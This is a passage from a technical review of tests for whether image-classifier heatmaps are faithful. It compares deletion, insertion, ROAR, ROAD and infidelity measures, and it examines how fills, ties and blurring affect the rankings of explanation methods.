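In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with more than 15 methods and 11 fills, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and fills that keep only certain spatial frequencies. With a ResNet50, the deletion ranking varied greatly between fills. The insertion ranking, based on 14,000 explanations, varied much less.

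Deletion scores are unstable because they depend on how the test alters pixels. In a linear model, the output is the sum of each pixel's brightness *x*(*i*) times a weight *w*(*i*), plus a constant. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by *w*(*i*) · *x*(*i*), so the deletion score is lowest when the pixels with the largest products are removed first. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients all rank pixels by this product in a linear model. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the output changes by *w*(*i*) / 2 on average, regardless of the pixel's original brightness.

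Suppose pixel P has a brightness of 0.4 and a weight of 3, and pixel Q has a brightness of 0.6 and a weight of 1. With a constant of zero, the output starts at 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8.

| Order | Outputs with a zero fill | Average outputs with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q | 1.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.8, 3.3, 3.8 |
| Q, then P | 1.8, 1.2, 0 | 1.8, 2.3, 3.8 |

Changing P first gives the lowest area with the zero fill, but changing Q first gives the lowest area with the noise. Opposite heatmaps therefore score best on the two tests, even though the model has no interactions and handles unusual images without trouble.

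Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients, which rank pixels by weight, are optimal for the noise fill. Their formula implies that the reverse order is best, as the example shows, because noise that is positive on average raises the output most at the pixels with the largest weights. This error doesn't affect their main point, that the best order depends on weight alone with the noise fill but on both weight and brightness with the other fill.

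The less reassuring explanation for the steady insertion ranking is that about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were not. Picard and colleagues measured this by comparing each altered image's internal features with those of the nearest training image. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, while most of the area under the deletion curve comes from the first few steps, when the photograph is almost intact.

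Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion gives the best scores to heatmaps that quickly make the image resemble the network's training images again. If so, spatially smooth maps have an advantage, because restoring a connected patch brings back recognisable shapes sooner than restoring scattered pixels. Tests with different fills could then produce the same ranking, even though it partly measures how compact the maps are.

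Picard and colleagues also tested SRG, with 12 methods and 10 fills, and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. They write in the main text that SRG does not entirely solve the problem, and in the appendix that it is as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' result to fills that remove more information, which the earlier study had not included. The number of methods also matters. Six methods have 720 possible orders and twelve have about 479 million, so an identical ranking is much less likely with twelve, even if every score moves only slightly. Picard and colleagues don't count the different rankings, so their result can't be compared directly with the 7 rankings in the earlier study.

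Blücher and colleagues prefer a fill that keeps the original prediction strong when random regions are hidden, but Picard and colleagues want the network's raw scores to drop as the fill replaces the photograph, without the image becoming too unusual. They give the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A deletion test with an inpainter removes the snow first and replaces it with more snow, so an accurate heatmap gets a bad score.

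None of the existing fills tested both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. A fill constructed for each network, by searching for an image that produces no activity in the layer before the class scores, gave a better compromise. However, the search makes the image neutral only as a whole, and pasting a piece of it beside the visible half of a fork may still create edges and patterns that the network responds to.

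Other results suggest that the fill matters less. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.965 between deletion scores with an average colour and with random noise, and of 0.816 between insertion scores with an average colour and with a blur. They conclude that the configuration has a limited effect on rankings. But these correlations seem to compare the same method's scores across photographs, and a photograph that the network recognises confidently will tend to have a large area under the curve with any fill. The fill could therefore still change the order of methods even when the correlations are high.

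### Retraining with ROAR

In principle, retraining removes the out-of-distribution problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, known as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works like this:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scored pixels in each photograph with a constant value.
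3. Train a new network on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs, and repeat for other shares and other methods.

In the retraining test, a large fall in accuracy is supposed to show that the heatmaps marked useful pixels. The retrained network has seen images with removed pixels during training, so unfamiliarity with the holes should not by itself lower its accuracy. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several explanation methods did little better than random rankings in this test.

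The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network recognises laid tables only by their forks, and an accurate heatmap marks every fork. Once the forks are removed, the new network can learn to use knives and plates, so its accuracy hardly falls and the accurate heatmap looks no better than a random one. A heatmap that marked all the cutlery would score better, although the original network ignored the knives. ROAR measures how much information about the class the marked pixels contain, and a network need not use all of it.

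Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing eight methods at five removal levels takes 40 training runs, even without repeats to measure the variation between runs.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class in a retraining test. If the heatmap follows a fork's outline and the test paints that area grey, the new network can learn that fork-shaped grey areas mean "fork", so its accuracy stays high.

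### Filling from the neighbours with ROAD

Rong, Leemann and colleagues addressed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) with a test called ROAD, for "remove and debias". It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Since some neighbours are also missing, it solves a large set of linear equations to find all the values together. The filled area blends into its surroundings, so its outline reveals less, and the test can use the original network without retraining it.

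When ROAD removes an isolated pixel, interpolation from its neighbours can largely restore it. For example, if the pixel had a value of 0.42 and its neighbours have values of 0.2 and 0.6, their average restores it as 0.40. The test then removes almost no information, and the output stays high. A heatmap of scattered pixels can therefore get a poor ROAD score even if the network uses those pixels. Alternatively, such pixels may carry little information of their own, and plain deletion may lower the output only because it adds specks to the photograph.

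Vandersmissen and Oramas applied insertion, deletion and ROAD to the same ResNet-50 heatmaps. They removed single pixels and used an average colour for insertion and deletion. The table's column of differences, which corresponds to SRG, is calculated from their scores. Among the methods in the table, AdaSISE takes its masks from patterns inside the network, and TAME trains an extra component to produce the maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the photograph.

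| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.508 | 0.170 |
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.506 | 0.166 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.201 |
| TAME | 0.611 | 0.176 | 0.435 | 0.206 |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.532 | 0.199 |
| Sliding patch | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.413 | 0.238 |
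| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 0.441 | 0.292 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 0.416 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 0.286 | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 0.456 | 0.185 |

RISE, AdaSISE, Grad-CAM and TAME all make coarse, smooth maps. Among the eight unblurred methods, they take the top four places for insertion and the bottom four for deletion. LRP has the best difference between the two scores, although it comes fifth for insertion and second for deletion.

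The blurred versions show that coarseness itself changes the scores, because blurring a map neither changes the network nor adds information about it. Blurring moved SmoothGrad from last place in ROAD to third and greatly improved its insertion score, but slightly worsened its deletion score. It also improved the insertion and ROAD scores of Integrated Gradients, but more than doubled the deletion score, where lower is better, and slightly lowered the difference between insertion and deletion.

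ROAD also takes much longer than a simple deletion test because it has to solve equations. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that its results correlated strongly with those of deletion with a blurred fill, which is far quicker. They leave users to choose between speed and theoretical soundness.

### Four ways to hide tissue in breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues used 116 test scans to compare four ways to hide patches from a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The first two filled the patches with black or white, set ten standard deviations below or above the average brightness and outside the range of any test scan. The third filled them with the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's calculations instead of filling them.

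The table gives deletion scores for a random order and four methods. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the network's internal activations, and the other two combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

| Heatmap | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
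| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scores about the same as a random order, most likely because the first few patches already ruin the scan for the network. If a three-class network gives every ruined scan the same three probabilities, they average one third across the classes, and all the scores in the black column are close to that. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176. The random scores rise from left to right, and the gap between the best method and the random order grows with them, as expected from the R-OMS argument.

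Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking of the methods changes with the fill, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swap first place, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in all four columns. The two methods scored similarly even though their maps of scans without a lesion looked noticeably different, so a good score doesn't single out one map as correct.

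The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the results may not carry over to better networks. Its low accuracy doesn't invalidate a test of fidelity, since a heatmap can accurately describe a poor network.

Access to the class label accounts for part of the difference between methods. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Comparing this version with the original would mostly measure whether a map is specific to one class.

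### Disagreement that no fill can remove

Insertion and deletion can prefer opposite heatmaps even if hiding a region has no side effects. Suppose a photograph has five equal regions: a plate, two forks and two pieces of tablecloth. The network outputs 1 if the plate and at least one fork are visible, and 0 otherwise. Heatmap X ranks the plate first, then the tablecloth, then the forks. Heatmap Y ranks one fork first, then the plate, the other fork and the tablecloth. These scores are original arithmetic:

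| Heatmap | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| X: plate, cloth, cloth, fork, fork | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Y: fork, plate, fork, cloth, cloth | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Hiding the plate is enough to remove the output, so X scores better on deletion. Y scores better on insertion because its first two regions are enough to produce the output. A map that ranked the plate first and a fork second would match X's deletion score and Y's insertion score, so the tests differ here only in how they rank two flawed maps.

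Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that many conflicts between tests arise because the tests check different things. They describe each test by three choices: which altered inputs it compares with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. Insertion, for example, restores the highest-ranked features, counts a high output as favourable and averages over the steps. They rewrite eight tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Some check whether the output depends on the marked features, some whether those features are enough to produce the output, and others, such as infidelity, whether the scores predict changes in the output.

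On this view, a heatmap has no definite meaning until someone decides what to use it for, so deletion and insertion results can differ without either being wrong. A doctor who suspects that a diagnosis rests on a smudge needs to know whether the diagnosis changes when the smudge is removed, which is closer to deletion. A developer who wants to know whether the smudge alone can trigger the diagnosis needs something closer to insertion.

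Shanklin and colleagues' case study concerns the reasons American lenders must give when they refuse credit, so applying their framework to heatmaps extends their work. The framework leaves out ROAR, because ROAR retrains the model, and it doesn't settle which fill to use. They accept that the fill may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others. If two fills both stand for "no fork" but give different rankings, deciding what the heatmap is for won't show which ranking to trust.

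### Intensities and ties

*Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) criticizes deletion, insertion and SRG for using only the order of the pixels, and proposes measures that also use the values. The simplest, sparsity, is the highest score divided by the mean score. If five regions have scores of 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the sparsity is 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6. With scores of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, it is about 1.2. The regions have the same order in both maps, so the deletion scores are the same, but the first map shows a single strong region and the second shows five of similar importance.

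Sparsity describes how a map looks and doesn't measure whether the network's evidence is equally concentrated. Squaring every score in the first map raises its sparsity to about 4.7 without querying the network again. The same paper also proposes deletion and insertion correlations, which take the scores' values into account as well.

Ties are a more practical problem. Many occlusion maps give groups of pixels the same score, but the formulas assume that a heatmap puts pixels in one definite order, and Blücher and colleagues describe that order as unique. A sliding patch with a stride of 8 gives 64 neighbouring pixels the same value, HiPe can leave 784 equal pixels in a block, and h-Shap gives every pixel it marks the same score. The software must then break the ties, often by position in the image.

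The effect can be large. Suppose h-Shap marks the fork and the plate equally, each fills a fifth of the photograph, and the tablecloth has no effect. With the outputs from the earlier h-Shap example, the same heatmap gets three different deletion scores, depending on the rule:

| Rule for ties | Outputs while the marked pixels disappear | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Fork first | 0.80, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.165 |
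| Plate first | 0.80, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.255 |
| Both in a single step | 0.80, 0.05 | 0.200 |

The first two scores differ by 0.09, whereas the best and worst of the four methods in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison differed by only 0.034 on average. Errors from ties will partly cancel over many photographs, but not necessarily completely. If the software removes tied pixels from the top down, the result depends on where photographers tend to place objects. If it removes them at random, it scatters small holes over the block, the kind of pattern that ResNet-50 classified as a crossword puzzle.

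Blurring a blocky heatmap breaks ties between pixels in the same block, so it can change the score without adding any information about the network. Pixels near a high-scoring neighbouring block move up the order, and those on the far side of their own block move down. Before concluding that the blur improved fidelity, a researcher would have to check that the gain in score is larger than the difference in score between tie-breaking rules.

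A researcher could supplement these tests with a rank correlation and a sum of gradients. A rank correlation compares two orders of the same pixels. The usual version gives tied pixels their average rank, so it needs no arbitrary rule for breaking ties. A sum of gradients over the heatmap adds up how sharply its values change from pixel to pixel, much like total variation, so it depends on the intensities and would register the edges of blocks.

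Neither rank correlation nor the sum of a map's gradients measures fidelity by itself. Rank correlation compares two maps, and two inaccurate maps can agree perfectly. A completely flat map has the lowest possible sum of gradients, whatever the network does. These metrics can supplement deletion and insertion scores by describing the shape of a map, but checking whether the model's evidence has the same shape requires further queries.

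### What a comparison should report

A published deletion or insertion score is hard to interpret without the settings behind it. At a minimum, a comparison of heatmaps should give:

- the fill, with results for at least two that differ strongly, such as a flat colour and an inpainter, and whether any method used the same fill to make or optimise its maps
- both removal orders with the same fill, as separate areas as well as their difference
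- the score of a random order for every fill, which shows how much room the test leaves for a good heatmap
- the size of the regions or steps, and the rule for ties
- the network, the class whose output the test follows, and whether that output is a probability or a raw score
- the uncertainty of the difference between two methods on the same photographs.

The last item requires pairing the two methods' scores by photograph. If both methods explain the same 1,000 photographs, a researcher can subtract one method's score from the other's for each photograph, then calculate the average difference and its margin of error. This removes most of the variation that comes from some photographs being easier to recognise than others, which would remain if the researcher calculated a separate average and interval for each method.

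Comparisons between smooth and sharp maps need an additional control. Researchers can blur each sharp map to roughly the width of the smooth one and test it with and without the blur, as Vandersmissen and Oramas did. If a method's advantage disappears after blurring, the original comparison was probably measuring coarseness.

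## Whether smoothing a heatmap costs fidelity

People smooth heatmaps in three ways. They can give the masks soft edges, which changes the images that the network receives, or blur the finished map, which changes only the scores. They can also make maps of many slightly altered copies of the photograph and average the maps pixel by pixel. The averaged map changes less when the photograph changes, but it is not necessarily smoother from one pixel to the next. Evidence that one of these methods improves fidelity does not show that the others do.

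### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, proposed one measure for fidelity and one for stability. Write Φ(*x*) for the heatmap of photograph *x*, and *I* for a random change to the photograph, so that the altered image is *x* − *I*. Infidelity is

INFD(Φ, *x*) = average over *I* of [ *I* · Φ(*x*) − ( *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) ) ]².

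The product *I* · Φ(*x*) is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its score. This is the drop in output predicted from the map, and the term in round brackets is the actual drop. In an occlusion map, each score already represents the effect of removing a pixel, so the predicted drop is the sum of the hidden pixels' scores. Infidelity is then the deletion error of You and colleagues, squared and averaged over random deletions.

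In the h-Shap example, hiding the fork lowers the output by 0.55, hiding the plate lowers it by 0.10, and hiding both lowers it by 0.75. If the test picks each of these deletions equally often, three simple maps get these results:

| Map | Fork's score | Plate's score | Errors for fork, plate and both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one object at a time | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0, 0, −0.10 | 0.0033 |
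| Shapley values | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05, 0.05, 0 | 0.0017 |
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.25, 0.20, −0.15 | 0.0417 |

The ranking depends on which deletions the test uses. If the test never hid both objects, the first map would be perfect. Yeh and colleagues prove that several methods are each optimal for a different choice of *I*: the plain gradient for tiny changes to single pixels, occlusion for removing one feature at a time, and Shapley values for a particular mix of random deletions.

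Their measure of stability is maximum sensitivity,

SENS(Φ, *x*, *r*) = largest value of ‖Φ(*y*) − Φ(*x*)‖ over all images *y* within distance *r* of *x*.

Nobody can test every nearby image. Yeh and colleagues tried 50 random ones per photograph, so their estimates may be too low.

The constant map gives the fork and the plate 0.30 each for every photograph and every network, so its maximum sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. But its infidelity is 25 times that of the Shapley values, and it contains no information about the network. Low sensitivity is therefore not evidence of fidelity.

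Very high sensitivity can be evidence against a heatmap's fidelity. Yeh and colleagues prove that if a map's predictions change much more than the network's output within a small neighbourhood of images, infidelity must be high for at least one of those images. Their result makes precise the link Jacovi and Goldberg draw between stability and accuracy.

### When averaging lowers both errors

Averaging gives each nearby image *z* a weight *k*(*x*, *z*), called a kernel. The weights add up to 1, and the averaged map is

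Φₖ(*x*) = sum over *z* of *k*(*x*, *z*) · Φ(*z*).

When the weights are Gaussian and the maps are gradients, this averaging is SmoothGrad. In their first theorem, which concerns stability, Yeh and colleagues show that the averaged map's maximum sensitivity is never higher than the weighted average of the original maps' maximum sensitivities.

The theorem on fidelity has conditions. Write *D*(*x*, *I*) for the actual drop *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*), and let

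- *C*₁ = average of [*D*(*z*, *I*) − *D*(*x*, *I*)]² divided by average of [*I* · Φ(*z*) − *D*(*x*, *I*)]²
- *C*₂ = average over *I* of [average over *z* of (*I* · Φ(*z*) − *D*(*x*, *I*))]², divided by the same quantity.

Both take the worst case over *x*. *C*₁ is small if the network responds to the same change in much the same way across the neighbourhood, compared with how wrong the maps are. *C*₂ is small if the maps' errors point in different directions and cancel. It equals 1 if every map makes the same error. The theorem then gives

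INFD(Φₖ, *x*) ≤ [ *C*₂ / (1 − 2√*C*₁) ] · weighted average of INFD(Φ, *z*).

The paper's stated condition is *C*₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the bound makes sense only if 1 − 2√*C*₁ is positive, so *C*₁ must be below 1/4. To guarantee an improvement, *C*₂ must also be less than 1 − 2√*C*₁. For example, *C*₂ must be below 0.6 if *C*₁ is 0.04, and below 0.2 if *C*₁ is 0.16. Even then, the improvement is relative to the average infidelity of the neighbouring maps, so a map that is unusually accurate for its own photograph could still get worse.

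Yeh and colleagues show how smoothing can improve fidelity, using a model of two inputs, *a* and *b*, whose gradient alternates between being nonzero only for *a* and only for *b*. At *a* = 20 and *b* = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient for *b* is zero, but raising *b* to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaged over a wide neighbourhood, the gradient is about 0.5 for each input, which correctly predicts a rise of 0.5 × 4 = 2.

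They also tested averaging on 50 images per dataset, using 200 noisy copies of each. The next table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST) and ImageNet photographs, without and then with averaging. The last row is for a map fitted to predict the effect of hiding random squares. They did not average this map.

| Map | Sensitivity, digits | Infidelity, digits | Sensitivity, ImageNet | Infidelity, ImageNet |
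|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Fitted to random squares | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

On ImageNet, averaging roughly halved the gradient map's sensitivity but lowered its infidelity by only 4%. The fitted map had by far the lowest infidelity, as expected, because it was fitted by hiding random squares and the test hides random squares too. It was also the least stable, with a sensitivity of 1.33. Yeh and colleagues scaled every map to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, so this is close to the difference of about 1.41 between two maps with nothing in common. Much of this instability may be sampling noise, because they fitted one score per 2 × 2 block of pixels, or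 12,544 scores for a 224 × 224 image, from 20,000 random squares.

Too much averaging can reduce fidelity. When Yeh and colleagues increased the size of the neighbourhood from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

They averaged only maps that use gradients. Averaging occlusion maps over 200 noisy copies would take 31,000 queries for the HiPe example with the fork and 1.6 million for RISE. Because RISE already averages over masks, a user could instead add fresh noise to the photograph for every mask, so that the same 8,000 queries cover both the masks and the neighbourhood.

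The theorem does not justify blurring a map, because it covers averaging the scores of the *same* pixel over different images, whereas a blur averages the scores of different pixels in one image. Shifting the photograph a few pixels in each direction and averaging the maps without realigning them would imitate a blur. But the theorem would then apply only if hiding a given set of pixels had much the same effect in every shifted copy. If a tine of the fork is only a few pixels wide, the shift moves it out of the hidden area and changes the effect. The guarantee can therefore fail where the evidence lies in fine details, which is also where a blur does the most damage.

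### Opposite conclusions about gradient maps

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, conclude that smoothing does cost fidelity. They measure roughness by expected frequency. This splits a map into waves of different fineness and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength of each wave:

EF = sum over frequencies ω of ω · *S*(ω),

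where *S*(ω) is the share of the map's power at that frequency. Lower values mean a smoother map. They then measure a method's loss of fidelity, the "explanation gap", by how far its expected frequency is from that of the raw gradient.

For a small convolutional network, the raw gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 on the paper's scale. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Integrated Gradients had a gap of only 0.007.

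The raw gradient always has a gap of zero, so under this definition any method that makes the map smoother loses fidelity. Yeh and colleagues instead test whether a map predicts the effect of large changes, which the raw gradient can get wrong, as in the example with *a* and *b*. The two papers can both be right about SmoothGrad because they test different claims. The gap is also a weak measure of distance, because it is zero for any two maps with the same expected frequency, even if they mark opposite corners of the photograph.

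Mehrpanah and colleagues found that roughness in a gradient map can come from the network itself. Most image networks use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there. When they trained the same network with a rounded version of ReLU, the expected frequency of its raw gradient fell from 0.390 to 0.202. They had not smoothed the map, so a smooth gradient map can accurately describe a smooth network.

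*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) suggests that the fidelity test matters as much as the smoothing. Its method, MeTFA, stabilises maps with repeated sampling and a statistical test. MeTFA slightly lowered the scores of some explanation methods on the usual fidelity tests but greatly raised them on versions designed to be robust to noise. The paper interprets this as a sign that the stabilised maps favour features the model uses robustly. However, the paper also proposed the robust tests, and a map designed to resist noise has an advantage on them.

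### How much noise justifies a blur

The following calculations, which are original arithmetic and not published results, show when the noise that a blur removes outweighs the evidence it misplaces.

Suppose a map has eight cells in a ring, so that none is at a border. One cell has a true score of 1 and the rest have 0. Each measured score also contains independent random noise with a variance of *s*², so the expected total squared error is 8*s*². Now replace every score with the average of the cell and its two neighbours. The true scores become 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which adds an error of

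(2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3.

Averaging three independent values divides the variance by three, so the noise falls from 8*s*² to 8*s*²/3, a drop of 16*s*²/3. The blur helps if this drop is greater than 2/3, that is, if *s*² is greater than 1/8.

The threshold depends on how the evidence is arranged:

| True scores | Error added by the blur | Blur helps if *s*² exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One cell at 1 | 2/3 | 1/8 |
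| Four adjacent cells at 1 | 4/9 | 1/12 |
| Four adjacent cells at 1/4 | 1/36 | 1/192 |
| One cell at +1 beside one at −1 | 20/9 | 5/12 |
| All eight cells equal | 0 | 0 |

A block of four cells has a lower threshold than a single cell because blurring distorts only the block's two ends. If the four cells share a total of 1 instead of having 1 each, the threshold is far lower, because blurring weak evidence causes less error and noise hides it more easily. The threshold is higher when neighbouring cells contain evidence for and against the class, because blurring makes the two cancel.

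The variance of sampling noise is inversely proportional to the number of queries. Suppose 100 queries give *s*² = 1/2 in the single-cell case. The last two columns use a weaker blur, which keeps more of the centre cell and gives the neighbours the weight that minimises error.

| Queries | Error without blur | Error with three-cell average | Best weight for each neighbour | Error with that weight |
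|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.87 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The three-cell average halves the error at 100 queries but triples it at 1,600. A slight blur still helps a little at 1,600 queries, but the best amount of blur shrinks towards zero as the noise disappears. If the blur stays the same as queries are added, it eventually adds more error than it removes.

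Real noise is often correlated between neighbouring pixels. In RISE, the errors form blotches about as wide as a mask cell, and a blur narrower than the blotches removes little of the error. If every pair of cells in the ring has a noise correlation of 0.9, the blur removes only a tenth as much noise as it would if the noise were independent, and the threshold for a single cell rises from 1/8 to 5/4.

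Methods without random masks, such as HiPe and the sliding patch, have no sampling noise, but the fill can still cause erratic errors. Changing the fill or shifting the grid might show how large those errors are, but repeating the run cannot.

For random masks, users can choose the blur width from the data. They make one map from each half of the masks, blur the first map by several widths, and measure the squared difference between each result and the unblurred second map. The second map's noise is independent of the first map, so on average it adds the same amount to every difference. The width with the smallest difference is therefore the best estimate of the right blur for a map made from half of the masks, and the full map needs slightly less blur. This recovers the map that unlimited queries would give, but it cannot undo the blur that the masks cause or correct errors that every mask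 shares.

### Soft masks and pixel-by-pixel scores

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*, tried to find out which parts of RISE account for its success. They combined several ways of dividing the photograph, sampling the masks and calculating the scores, and tested the combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The photographs were divided into a 7 × 7 grid or about 49 superpixels. These are the results for symmetric relevance gain (SRG), on a scale where 100 is the maximum:

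| Regions | Rule for scores | One score per region | One score per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | RISE | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Grid | LIME | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Superpixels | RISE | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Superpixels | LIME | 17.4 | 18.2 |

Scoring each pixel separately improved the result in all 15 combinations of regions and scoring rules. But every mask in the experiment had soft edges. The two columns come from the same kind of masked images and differ only in the last step, which gives pixel *p* a weighted average of the region scores:

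*w*(*p*) = [ sum over regions *s* of *w*(*s*) · *M*ₛ(*p*) ] / [ sum over regions *s* of *M*ₛ(*p*) ].

Here *M*ₛ(*p*) is how strongly the mask for region *s* affects the pixel. A pixel halfway between the centres of two grid cells with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gets 0.6. This step smooths the finished map. Pihlgren and Främling never tested hard masks, so their experiment doesn't show that soft masks are better, despite the paper's title.

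Some of the 1.7-point gain may come from breaking ties between pixels. When each region has one score, all 1,024 pixels in a grid cell of a 224-pixel photograph are tied, and the software removes them in an arbitrary fixed order. The test uses ten images, from fully visible to fully hidden, so each step removes a ninth of the photograph, or 5.4 cells. The first step hides five whole cells and part of a sixth. The tie rule affects only which pixels in the sixth cell are hidden. That cell is 2% of the photograph, but the gain is small enough that ties could explain part of it.

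The rest of the gain must come from changing the order between regions. Ranking a pixel higher because a neighbouring region scores high is reasonable if evidence continues across a grid's arbitrary borders. It should help less with superpixels, whose borders already follow the picture, and there the gain for RISE was only 0.8. To separate the two effects, a researcher could keep the original order of the regions and use the smoothed scores only to order the pixels inside each one, so that any remaining gain would come from breaking ties.

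The number of masks mattered more than how pixels were scored. With random masks and RISE's scoring rule, SRG rose from 16.0 with 50 masks to 22.9 with 400 and 25.6 with the full 4,000 or 8,000. If smoothing helps mainly by reducing noise, its benefit should shrink as the number of masks grows. Pihlgren and Främling average the gain from smoothing over all numbers of masks, so their results can't show whether it does.

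Cooper and colleagues tested soft masks directly in HiPe and found that they slightly worsened the results, but give no figures. They suggest that people may prefer smooth masks and maps for their appearance rather than their explanatory power.

The two results are compatible because Cooper and colleagues changed the images that the network received, while Pihlgren and Främling changed only the resulting scores. HiPe also has less to gain from soft edges because it hides one square at a time, whereas RISE hides about half of the photograph in scattered pieces, which creates many false contours.

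Soft edges also weaken HiPe's test of each square, because they leave some of the evidence visible. Enlarging a square of 2 × 2 hidden cells by interpolation leaves only its middle quarter fully hidden. In the first round, the fully hidden area is 28 × 28 pixels instead of 56 × 56, and the mask also dims a strip 14 pixels wide outside the square. These less precise scores then determine which areas HiPe tests next.

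### What people make of smooth maps

Pihlgren and Främling acknowledge that people may not notice their gain. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed gradient maps from three versions of a network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The first version had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The third added a blur to the values inside the network, after an early layer. Participants saw 20 images of clothing and everyday objects, with a map from each version, and rated two statements from 1 to 5.

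| Network | Map gives enough information | Trust in the classification | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial training and internal blur | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Fidelity improved much less than the ratings. Between the first network and the third, the gradient maps' scores on a version of the ROAD test where higher is better rose from 0.22 to 0.23 for clothing and from 0.20 to 0.24 for everyday objects. Participants also trusted the third network more, although it got about 80% of test images right compared with 90% for the first. Most of the increase in ratings came from adversarial training, and the internal blur added only 0.06 points of trust.

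This study doesn't test blurring a finished map, because each version was a different network. The ratings also don't measure whether participants understood the networks any better.

Yeh and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the correct answers were known. They made pictures with an animal in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then used heatmaps to judge which half a network had used. They were right 47% of the time with gradient maps, 50% with averaged gradient maps and 53% with Integrated Gradients. Random guessing would give 50%. Each figure is based on 32 answers, so only one answer separates each score from the next. Averaging lowered the gradient map's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but did not noticeably help people.

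People were right 88% of the time with a map fitted to predict the effect of removing either half, but that map was designed for the question they had to answer. A similar test could measure how much blurring a map helps. Researchers would show people maps of the same network with and without the blur and ask which of two regions would lower the output more if hidden. They would then hide each region in turn to check the answers.
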